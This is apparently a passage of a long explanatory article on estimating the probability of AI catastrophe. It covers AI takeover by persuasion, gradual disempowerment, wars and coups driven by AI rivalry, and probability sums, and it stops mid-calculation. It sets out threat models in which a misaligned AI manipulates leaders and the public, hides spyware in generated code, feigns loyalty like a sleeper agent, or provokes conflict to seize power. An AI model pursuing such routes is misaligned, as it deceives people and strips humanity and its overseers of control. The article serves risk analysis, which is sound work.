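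| Chance of extinction, given a takeover | Extinction through takeover, if takeover is 20% likely |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 25% (Greenblatt's original estimate) | 5% |
| 78% (implied by Levin's figures, including a remnant in a zoo) | 16% |
| 90% | 18% |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest, and a reader who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that these people disagree about whether AI is dangerous. One person's estimate can also change a lot. A participant in the 2023 discussion first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then said it felt more like a third, and later settled on perhaps 20%. That change would cut the person's overall estimate of the chance of near-total death by more than half, even if their estimate of the chance of takeover stayed the same.

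Greenblatt thinks that whether the chance of death after a takeover is 10% or 90% should have little effect on what people do, because a takeover would cost humanity most of its future even if everybody lived. One of Soares's critics replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought that campaigners who predict certain death without good grounds would be making the same mistake as a climate activist who claims that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. For someone who mainly wants to stay alive, halving the chance of death after a takeover is worth as much as halving the chance of the takeover.

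## Could AI take power by persuasion, without violence?

AI systems could gain power without violence if people gave it to them willingly. A misaligned system might deliberately win influence over leaders and the public. Or people might hand over work and decisions bit by bit, because AI does each job better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take back control. This loss of control could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its owner asked.

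### Winning over leaders and the public

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take over a country with only a little more persuasive skill than the most gifted humans. The AI would pick several ambitious people, advise them all, and put more effort into those who made progress. Once one of them ruled a country, he could order his subordinates to build whatever industry and weapons the AI wanted, and AI surveillance would help ensure they obeyed. The AI could discard him when machines no longer needed human help. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a similar scenario, in which an AI combines persuasion with social engineering (tricking people into giving it access or information) and long-term planning.

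The essay's main evidence is that humans have done this already. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte each came to control a state, and none of them had superhuman abilities. Someone might object that they were lucky, but the essay points out that an AI could also wait for luck. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance. Backing many candidates would help too. If each had a 1% chance of taking over a country, and their fortunes were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is

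$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The 1% is only an illustration. The real figure is hard to estimate because the few who succeeded are much better documented than the many who tried. The candidates' chances would also be linked, since exposing one AI-backed politician would make people suspicious of the others.

The three men are poor examples of taking power without violence. Bonaparte came to power in a military coup, Lenin's party staged an armed uprising and then fought a civil war, and Hitler had a paramilitary force behind him when the president lawfully appointed him chancellor. Their careers suggest that a persuasive leader can recruit others to use force. An AI that copied them might cause much bloodshed.

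The essay also suggests that an AI could take a shorter path to power by persuading the heads of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well, and an AI that won one of them over could reach almost a billion people through the company's chatbot and hide spyware in the code that its models write. The essay's evidence that these executives would be easy to persuade is thin, mostly impressions of their personalities. The essay also cites people who damaged their lives after becoming absorbed in conversations with a chatbot. Those cases show that some people are vulnerable, but not that an AI can choose whom to influence or steer them towards a complicated political goal.

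One commenter asked what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed humans to run civilisation. Another answered that it would convince everybody that alignment was solved, speed up robot production, and then take over. In that scenario, persuasion comes before a direct attack and makes it easier.

### How persuasive is AI?

The best evidence on whether AI can out-argue skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British political issue, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an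 AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
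|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The coached debaters still lost to the AI, even though they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

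The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

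In a takeover, this kind of advantage would probably be more useful for persuading the public than heads of state. One system can hold millions of conversations at once, and most of the people it talks to have nobody to check its claims. A president deciding whether to give an AI control of the army has months to think and a staff to look for mistakes. The experiments don't show that AI is better than an expert human at persuading someone who has that much time and help.

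The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that AI's effect on people's opinions can be unrelated to its effect on their actions.

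An older model had less success against debaters. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters judged the model the winner of 51.2% of them, and its average score ranked sixth among the 21 participants. Judging who debated better is different from changing one's own mind, so the gap between the two studies' results doesn't measure how much AI has improved.

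### From a conversation to political power

Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 respondents from the first three experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found a more lasting effect, with 36 to 42% remaining after one month.

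These results come from one or a few conversations with a stranger, but many people talk to a chatbot every week. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or even strengthen it. Nobody knows yet, and the answer matters more to this threat model than the result of another contest against debaters would.

The participants also heard only one side. In an election or a fight over regulation, opponents can reply, and they can use AI too. If both sides had equally persuasive systems, their advantages might cancel out, or the advantage might pass to the companies that decide what their models will argue for. A misaligned model that both sides relied on would be in an even stronger position, because it could influence the contest whichever side won.

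Even a lasting change in public opinion would not put an AI in charge of a government. Officials would also have to obey its orders, courts would have to allow them, and rivals would have to fail to remove whoever gave it the power. The experiments tested none of this. They involved paid volunteers and stakes of at most £1, and the sample did not include people who would refuse to talk to a persuasive AI. The results do make it hard to argue that AI is less persuasive than experts, but the chance that it could use this skill to take control of a state remains a matter of judgement.

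### Handing over power bit by bit

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control without anybody seizing it. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people, and this dependence helps more than voting and consumer choice do. We tend to overlook it because it has always been there, but AI could remove it.

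About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the total. Businesses make what people want because workers spend what they earn. If AI does most jobs better, companies that keep human workers will lose to those that don't. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the change. As wages disappear, consumers have less influence over what the economy produces. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so the early years could look like a success.

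An ideology that destroys its believers tends to die with them, which has helped protect culture from harmful ideologies. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of the world's stories and ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without healthy human believers. People may also form close attachments to AI companions, which would give those systems influence over what their users want and believe.

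Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who treats them badly enough risks losing revenue or facing a coup, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that get most of their revenue from oil already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police would depend on its citizens even less. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft laws, explain them and carry them out.

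People would try to use one of these institutions to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of that money lobbying against restrictions. A country that restricted AI on its own might fall behind its rivals, so Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits to be stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

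They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say over the future. In the extreme one, they can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the same path, from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't afford what they need to survive.

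The step from lost jobs to lost control is the most doubtful part of the argument. People could still own the AI systems, and owners can live well without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution might keep people comfortable, but they argue that it wouldn't keep them powerful. They cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats did not starve, however, so their example supports the milder version of the argument much better than the extreme one.

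### Would people notice and resist?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began with a conversation with a friend who believed there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders quickly find and remove any easy profit. Similarly, political rivals are always looking for advantages, so a newcomer can't gain much power before others react. People also adapt to a new trick after seeing it used, whereas software stays vulnerable until someone fixes it.

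Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises the gradual scenarios for including the feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and a strike by American screenwriters. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

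This is a good argument against the view that gradual disempowerment is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he expects people whose income depends on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend it. Strikers have leverage because employers need them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose that leverage as AI improved, so they would have to act early, perhaps while wages were still rising and the danger was hard to see.

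Knowing that a message comes from AI may not protect people much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. If resistance grew strong enough to threaten the new order, it could lead to fighting, which would make a peaceful takeover less likely without making people safe.

### What counts as a violent takeover?

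People disagree about what counts as a "violent" AI takeover, and the definition affects which arguments apply to takeover by persuasion. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) observes that the classic case for AI risk assumes systems so capable that they could take over very easily, by many different paths. Matthew Barnett replied that even an easy takeover might not be worth it. An AI could attack and try to take everything, or trade within the law and become very rich. If trade already got it nearly everything it wanted, even a small downside to violence could outweigh what it would gain by attacking. Barnett defined a violent takeover as one that acquires power unlawfully or destructively, and conceded that his argument didn't cover a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people hand over control voluntarily.

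Another participant thought this left out too much and gave two deliberately extreme examples. In one, AI systems invent an ideology so compelling that people worship the AI systems and willingly starve to feed the robot economy. In the other, AI systems bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution from factories that build copies of themselves. The factories spread across the ocean floor and boil the oceans, which kills everybody except the politicians, who get special protection.

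Barnett said he would call the second example both violent and unlawful, unless bribery was legal and nobody tried to stop the factories. His opponent told him to replace the bribes with legal lobbying, and argued that we don't usually call it violence when coal companies cause floods by warming the climate. The opponent added that a lawful and peaceful process need not be voluntary, since most of the people who die in the example never agreed to anything.

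They were partly arguing about different features of the same event. Barnett's definition concerns how the AI gains power, so lawful lobbying might not count as violent even if the result is deadly. But "destructively" could also cover the boiling of the oceans, which would make the example violent even if the lobbying was legal. Ryan Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power gained through deals that the AI systems largely honour. Read strictly, it would not count the example as a takeover, even though everyone else died, because the AI kept its promise to the protected politicians.

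The label shouldn't affect an estimate of the probability of extinction, because everyone in the example dies either way. But it matters a lot for Barnett's reassuring argument, which gives an AI a reason to avoid fighting, breaking the law and provoking resistance. An AI that followed this reasoning and got very rich legally would be well placed to change the law. So someone who accepts his argument should lower their estimate for direct attack, but part of that probability may move to takeover by persuasion.

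### What this does to the figures

Let F be a permanent takeover by force, and N a permanent loss of human control without force. If the two don't overlap, the probability that humanity loses control is P(F) + P(N). The chance of extinction by these routes is

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(F)\,P(\text{extinction} \mid F) + P(N)\,P(\text{extinction} \mid N)$$

Suppose someone gives a forcible AI takeover a 10% chance and thinks it would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, so their figure for extinction is 2.5%. They then read about gradual disempowerment and add a 10% chance that humans lose control peacefully. Their figure for losing control doubles to 20%. If they think a peaceful loss of control has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, because AI systems later kill people or let them die, their figure for extinction rises only to 3.5%. If they put that chance at 80%, their figure for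 extinction rises to 10.5%.

Andrew Critch, a co-author of the taxonomy of extinction scenarios, is close to the pessimistic end. In a 2024 estimate that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. His probability of a gradual loss of control must be at least 50%, since the estimate covers only cases that end in extinction. The estimate also includes some violent scenarios, because he lists armed conflict as a possible cause of death, along with pollution and resource depletion.

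A person's P(doom) estimate may already include some of the probability of a takeover by persuasion. Carlsmith's six steps can include a misaligned system that gains power by manipulation, provided it does enough damage along the way, so adding that case again would count it twice. The six steps leave out obedient systems that gradually make people irrelevant. An estimate with a short deadline also excludes much of this gradual change, because institutions may take decades to stop depending on people.

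The effect therefore depends on the wording of the question. A researcher who came to believe in gradual disempowerment should give a higher answer to the AI Impacts question, which counts permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. They could leave their answer to the 2022 tournament's extinction question almost unchanged if they expected people to live on comfortably without power. If they expected the milder version, in which people are richer than today but no longer in charge, they would have to decide whether that was severe enough to count in the AI Impacts question.

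## How would war and political breakdown change the risk?

Governments could go to war over AI, or fall to a coup, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Instability can change P(doom) in three ways. A war between rival states over AI could itself be the catastrophe, if it killed hundreds of millions of people. A misaligned AI could also provoke a conflict so that people are too busy fighting each other to resist the AI. And rivalry can make other disasters more likely even without any fighting, because governments and companies in a hurry take less care over safety.

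Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to build superintelligence might lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI. These dangers can make each other worse. They quote a scenario by Lukas Gloor in which a misaligned AI sends copies of its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, preferably ones with little to lose, and promises to help them dominate the world. The offer would appeal most to governments that already feared their rivals.

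### Why states might fight over AI

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that they can't trust each other's promises. Suppose country A is about to build a superintelligence that would let it disarm country B. Both would be better off if A promised to leave B alone and B believed it. But once A had the system, nobody could punish it for breaking the promise, so B might attack while it still could.

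A simple model shows how afraid B would have to be. Let peace be worth 1 to B and subjugation 0, and let p be the chance that waiting ends in subjugation. Waiting is then worth 1 − p. If w is the average value to B of attacking, allowing for the chance that the attack fails or escalates, B does better by attacking when

$$w > 1 - p \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p > 1 - w$$

If all-out war is worth only 0.1 to B, B would have to be more than 90% sure that waiting will end in subjugation before it chose war. But if sabotaging A's data centres is worth 0.8, B would only have to think subjugation is more than 20% likely before it chose sabotage. On these made-up numbers, B would try sabotage long before it considered a nuclear strike. The chance of nuclear war would then depend heavily on how A responded to the sabotage.

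Rendall and his co-authors see several reasons to doubt that a government would launch a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over computing that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status already causes tension.

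Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by being ready to disable any project that gets too close. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. A side that guesses wrong may act too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

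Governments would find it difficult to judge their relative military strength. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capabilities, and the available tests of those capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each expect to win a war against the other. A government with a secret technological advantage can't easily prove it, because a demonstration would give its rival a chance to copy the technology or prepare a defence. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its computer systems.

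Military AI would also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a sudden attack might let an AI system decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of that decision. Several governments have said they will keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, especially a weaker one that was falling behind. An AI might reason more calmly than a frightened general, but it might also miss something a person would grasp, or an enemy might trick it. These errors matter because many forecasters expect that a nuclear war would start by mistake. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 report on nuclear risk, professional forecasters judged an accident or a response to a false alarm the most likely way for the conflict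 to turn nuclear.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country having enough weapons left after a surprise attack to retaliate, which is called a second strike. AI might undermine this by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defences that let almost nothing through. Fearon thinks countries could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly believed its missiles were becoming useless might fire them in a crisis.

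### How rivalry affects safety

An AI race can raise P(doom) even without a war. It leaves less time for alignment research and gives developers a reason to keep their work secret, so outsiders have less chance to find mistakes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials who see losing to a rival as unacceptable might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

The least careful developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to switch on. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65%. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a leading model, so there are far fewer serious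 competitors. With three developers, the chance of at least one mistake would still be about 27%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should race to stay ahead, because a country with a comfortable lead would have time to slow down and work on alignment. This could work if the leader did slow down and its rivals accepted being behind, but Rendall and colleagues doubt both. They point out that China might attack before it fell too far behind, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

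They also question whether the two countries are racing to superintelligence. In public, China does not clearly talk or act as though it is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. If he is right, some of the danger is avoidable, though the story could start a real race by leading China to believe it has to compete.

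A P(doom) figure may already include this effect, so anyone adding it should check first. For example, Carlsmith's six steps allow for companies that release a doubtful system to keep up with competitors. Someone who comes to expect fiercer rivalry should raise the probabilities of those steps and add a separate term only for deaths in wars between people.

### Coups with few human supporters

Political breakdown could also begin inside one country. Anyone planning a coup needs help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make a coup possible without their help, even in established democracies.

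The simplest way to stage a coup with AI would be to replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader. For example, an army might buy robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival, and train them to follow both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order. The robot force wouldn't have to be large, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

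The head of an AI company staffed mostly by AI systems could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, and the army could eventually buy one of them and put it in charge of weapons. Researchers have already made AI "sleeper agents" that hide a goal until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations.

The third danger is that a few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into robots the army already owns. All of this would require AI far more capable than today's, and Davidson and his co-authors give no probability for it.

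A coup might not kill many people, so its effect on P(doom) depends on what happens next. A ruler who needed neither workers nor soldiers could commit atrocities without fear of strikes or mutiny. If his country led the world in AI, he might extend his rule to other countries and use AI to preserve it indefinitely. The AI systems he relied on might also be misaligned and only pretending to be loyal, in which case they could later take power from him in an AI takeover. A permanent human dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. But respondents to the AI Impacts survey might disagree about whether it counts as disempowerment of humanity, since the dictator is human.

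Measures that reduce racing between AI developers can make a coup easier. Merging all of a country's AI work into one project would end the competition between its companies, but it would also give a few people control of the best systems. Forethought therefore recommends avoiding such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that outside experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that no one person be allowed to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors think the risk of a coup could become very low if measures like these are in place early enough.

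### How likely is nuclear war anyway?

To judge how much AI adds to the risk of war, we need a baseline estimate of that risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts. Respondents estimated the probability of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, defined as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. The median was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10%.

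The 2022 tournament set its threshold for a catastrophe much higher, at more than 10% of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Nuclear experts | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 8% | – | 4% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | – | 12% | 2.1% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.55% | – | 0.074% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | – | 3% | 0.38% |

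Even these baselines are inconsistent. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Those in the 2024 survey gave only a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045, although a far smaller disaster should be more likely. The five extra years can't explain the difference. The two studies used different groups at different times, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the baseline is clearly uncertain by a factor of two or more.

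Past forecasts don't settle the matter either. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 national security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but that doesn't show the experts were wrong, since events with a 20% chance usually don't happen. Forecasters in the tournament also disagreed about how to count past cases. Forecasting Research Institute staff found that the most common starting rate was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the 10% threshold, but some forecasters counted any hostile use of a nuclear weapon.

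Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China invades Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, from 5% to 10%. If x is the risk without an invasion, then

$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times x = 5\%$$

and x is about 3.3%. Now suppose that competition over AI and chips raised the chance of an invasion from 25% to 50%. The overall risk would rise from 5% to about 6.7%. The sum is rough, and AI could affect nuclear risk in many other ways. But it suggests that a large effect on one crisis would have a fairly small effect on the total.

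### Many deaths, few extinctions

The tournament's superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecasts by their median catastrophe forecasts gives a rough estimate that 1.9% of nuclear catastrophes and 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) shows a wider gap on the forecasting website Metaculus, where the implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to near-extinction was about 3% for nuclear war and 51% for AI.

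The tournament's forecasters expected survivors because a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. They disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could be enough to trigger a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global war would. This disagreement probably helps explain why the nuclear experts' figure was twice the superforecasters' for mass death but seven times theirs for extinction. There were only 13 nuclear experts, so a few could have moved their median a lot.

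If AI tripled the chance of nuclear catastrophe this century without making the wars any deadlier, the superforecasters' probability of a war killing more than 800 million people would rise from 4% to 12%, an increase of 8 percentage points. Their probability of extinction would rise from 0.074% to about 0.22%, an increase of about 0.15 percentage points. Someone who heard only the extinction figure would hardly notice the much larger rise in the risk of mass death.

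This calculation would be too optimistic if AI changed the weapons as well. A war fought with engineered pathogens could reach places that no missile would target, and the nuclear forecasts are of little use for estimating how many people would survive it. Rivalry can also add to extinction risk by making an AI takeover more likely. If hurried work on AI raised the chance of takeover by 5 percentage points, and a quarter of takeovers led to extinction (Greenblatt's original estimate), the chance of extinction would rise by 1.25 points. That is about eight times the increase from tripling the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk from nuclear war.

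### Damage that builds up

A society can also become easier to destroy over time. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligence causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones. Accumulative risks come from smaller harms that gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. AI might contribute through harms that would not look catastrophic individually, such as cyberattacks, propaganda, job losses and distrust of governments.

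Years of smaller crises can greatly increase the risk of permanent collapse by making recovery from a major war less likely, even if major wars become no more frequent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major war this century. If civilisation has a 2% chance of never recovering from it, the risk of permanent collapse from such a war is 0.4%. If smaller crises raise that 2% to 10%, the risk becomes 2%. A forecaster who looked only at the chance of war, or only at AI systems that seize power, would miss this change.

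A war's effect on later AI risk is much harder to predict. The surviving powers might be frightened and hostile and rush to build powerful AI with less care than before, or they might become more wary of dangerous technology. A war that destroyed chip factories could delay AI by years and give researchers time to make it safer, although governments at war would have other priorities. Nobody has a comparable case to learn from, so an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 should probably allow for war either raising or lowering the risk from AI.

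### Would a war over AI count as AI doom?

Suppose that in 2035 a government launches a nuclear strike because it believes its rival is months away from superintelligence. No AI system has disobeyed instructions. The war kills 500 million people, and the survivors eventually rebuild. Whether this war counts toward P(doom) depends on how the question is worded and, for some wordings, on the number of deaths.

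| Published question | 500 million deaths | 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 (nuclear survey, 2024) | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years (tournament, 2022) | No | Yes |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years (LEAP, 2026) | No | Yes |
| AI causes a catastrophe of that size (LEAP, 2026) | No | Unclear |
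| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI (Christiano, 2023) | No | No |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (AI Impacts) | No | No |
| All humans die within a decade (Hubinger, 2026) | No | No |

A war could thus kill about six times as many people as the Second World War and still fall below the threshold of every AI question in the table, whether or not AI caused it. With a billion deaths, the cause starts to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute says its LEAP question covers a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", and people could reasonably disagree about whether a war that humans started out of fear of AI counts.

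The 2022 tournament had a rule for this, at least for nuclear weapons. It counted deaths that would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons within the previous year, so deaths from famine after a nuclear war would count. If we apply the same test to AI, a war that began when an AI warning system falsely reported an attack would probably count too. The imagined war of 2035 is harder to classify. There would have been no strike without the rival's AI programme, but the programme might never have produced a superintelligence, and the attackers were reacting to a prediction.

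A question about AI failure would count different scenarios. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters have estimated that if a global catastrophe occurs, there is a 28% chance it will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". On a separate question in the series, they put the chance that it will be due to nuclear war at 26%. The false alarm seems to fit both descriptions. The preventive strike fits the nuclear one better, because the neighbour was frightened by the AI programme's success rather than a failure. The campaign group PauseAI has a broader explanation of P(doom), which includes "AI causing a nuclear war".

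It may be better to compare the risk with and without advanced AI than to decide whether AI caused each war. Doctors often can't say whether smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, but they can estimate how many fewer cases there would be if nobody smoked. Similarly, if someone gives a 4% chance of nuclear mass death this century without advanced AI and 10% with it, AI adds 6 percentage points, or 60% of the total risk with AI. Counting the full 10% as AI doom would include wars that would have happened anyway, while counting none of it would leave out most of the danger.

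### Could AI make war less likely?

Advanced AI might also lower the risk. Rendall and colleagues note that rapid economic growth could ease conflicts over scarce resources. AI could help inspectors check that countries are keeping to arms control agreements, and could give leaders better advice when they are tired or angry. It might even solve the problem of broken promises, because two governments that trusted the same AI system to enforce a treaty could bind themselves in a way that is impossible today. AI might also make some nuclear weapons harder to destroy, which would strengthen deterrence.

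Someone with no idea which effects will win might suppose that AI is equally likely to multiply the risk of nuclear war by ten or divide it by ten. That sounds neutral, but the average risk is then

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 5.05$$

times what it was. A tenfold fall from a 0.2% annual risk removes only 0.18 percentage points, while a tenfold rise adds 1.8. However, the answer depends heavily on the choice of ten. If AI were equally likely to double the risk or halve it, the average would be only 1.25 times the original. The calculation does show that uncertainty about AI's effect is itself a reason for some concern, because a small risk has much more room to grow than to shrink.

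A stronger objection to the hopeful view is that AI's dangerous effects could arrive before its helpful ones. Governments would need years of experience before they trusted an AI to judge treaties or inspect a rival's laboratories, but fear of a rival's AI can spread as soon as the technology looks promising. Slowing AI development would allow more time to build trust, though a temporary pause could make matters worse if some countries kept working in secret or everybody raced once it ended.

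Governments could also reduce the risk without waiting for better AI. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%. Reviews of how each country might launch weapons by accident would cut it by 20%, and a package of six such policies would halve it. By those estimates, the package would cancel out a doubling of the risk by AI. The same experts gave the network and the reviews only a 15% chance each of happening.

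## How much does the total change with the threat model?

A forecaster who takes force, persuasion and political breakdown all seriously can combine them with the same kind of sum as for takeovers with and without force, now with one term for each route:

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \sum_i P(R_i)\,P(\text{outcome} \mid R_i)$$

Each R_i is a route, such as direct attack. Loss of control, mass death and extinction each need their own sum, because a route that often ends in one may rarely end in another. The formula is correct only if no possible future belongs to more than one route.

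### A worked example

Suppose the forecaster gives direct attack a 4% chance of occurring this century, persuasion 8% and instability 8%. All the numbers in this example are fictional. A route counts as occurring even if it fails, as when people defeat an attack.

| Route | Chance that it occurs | Lasting loss of control, given the route | Mass death, given the route | Extinction, given the route |
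|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 4% | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| Persuasion | 8% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Instability | 8% | 15% | 40% | 1% |

Her probability of lasting loss of control is

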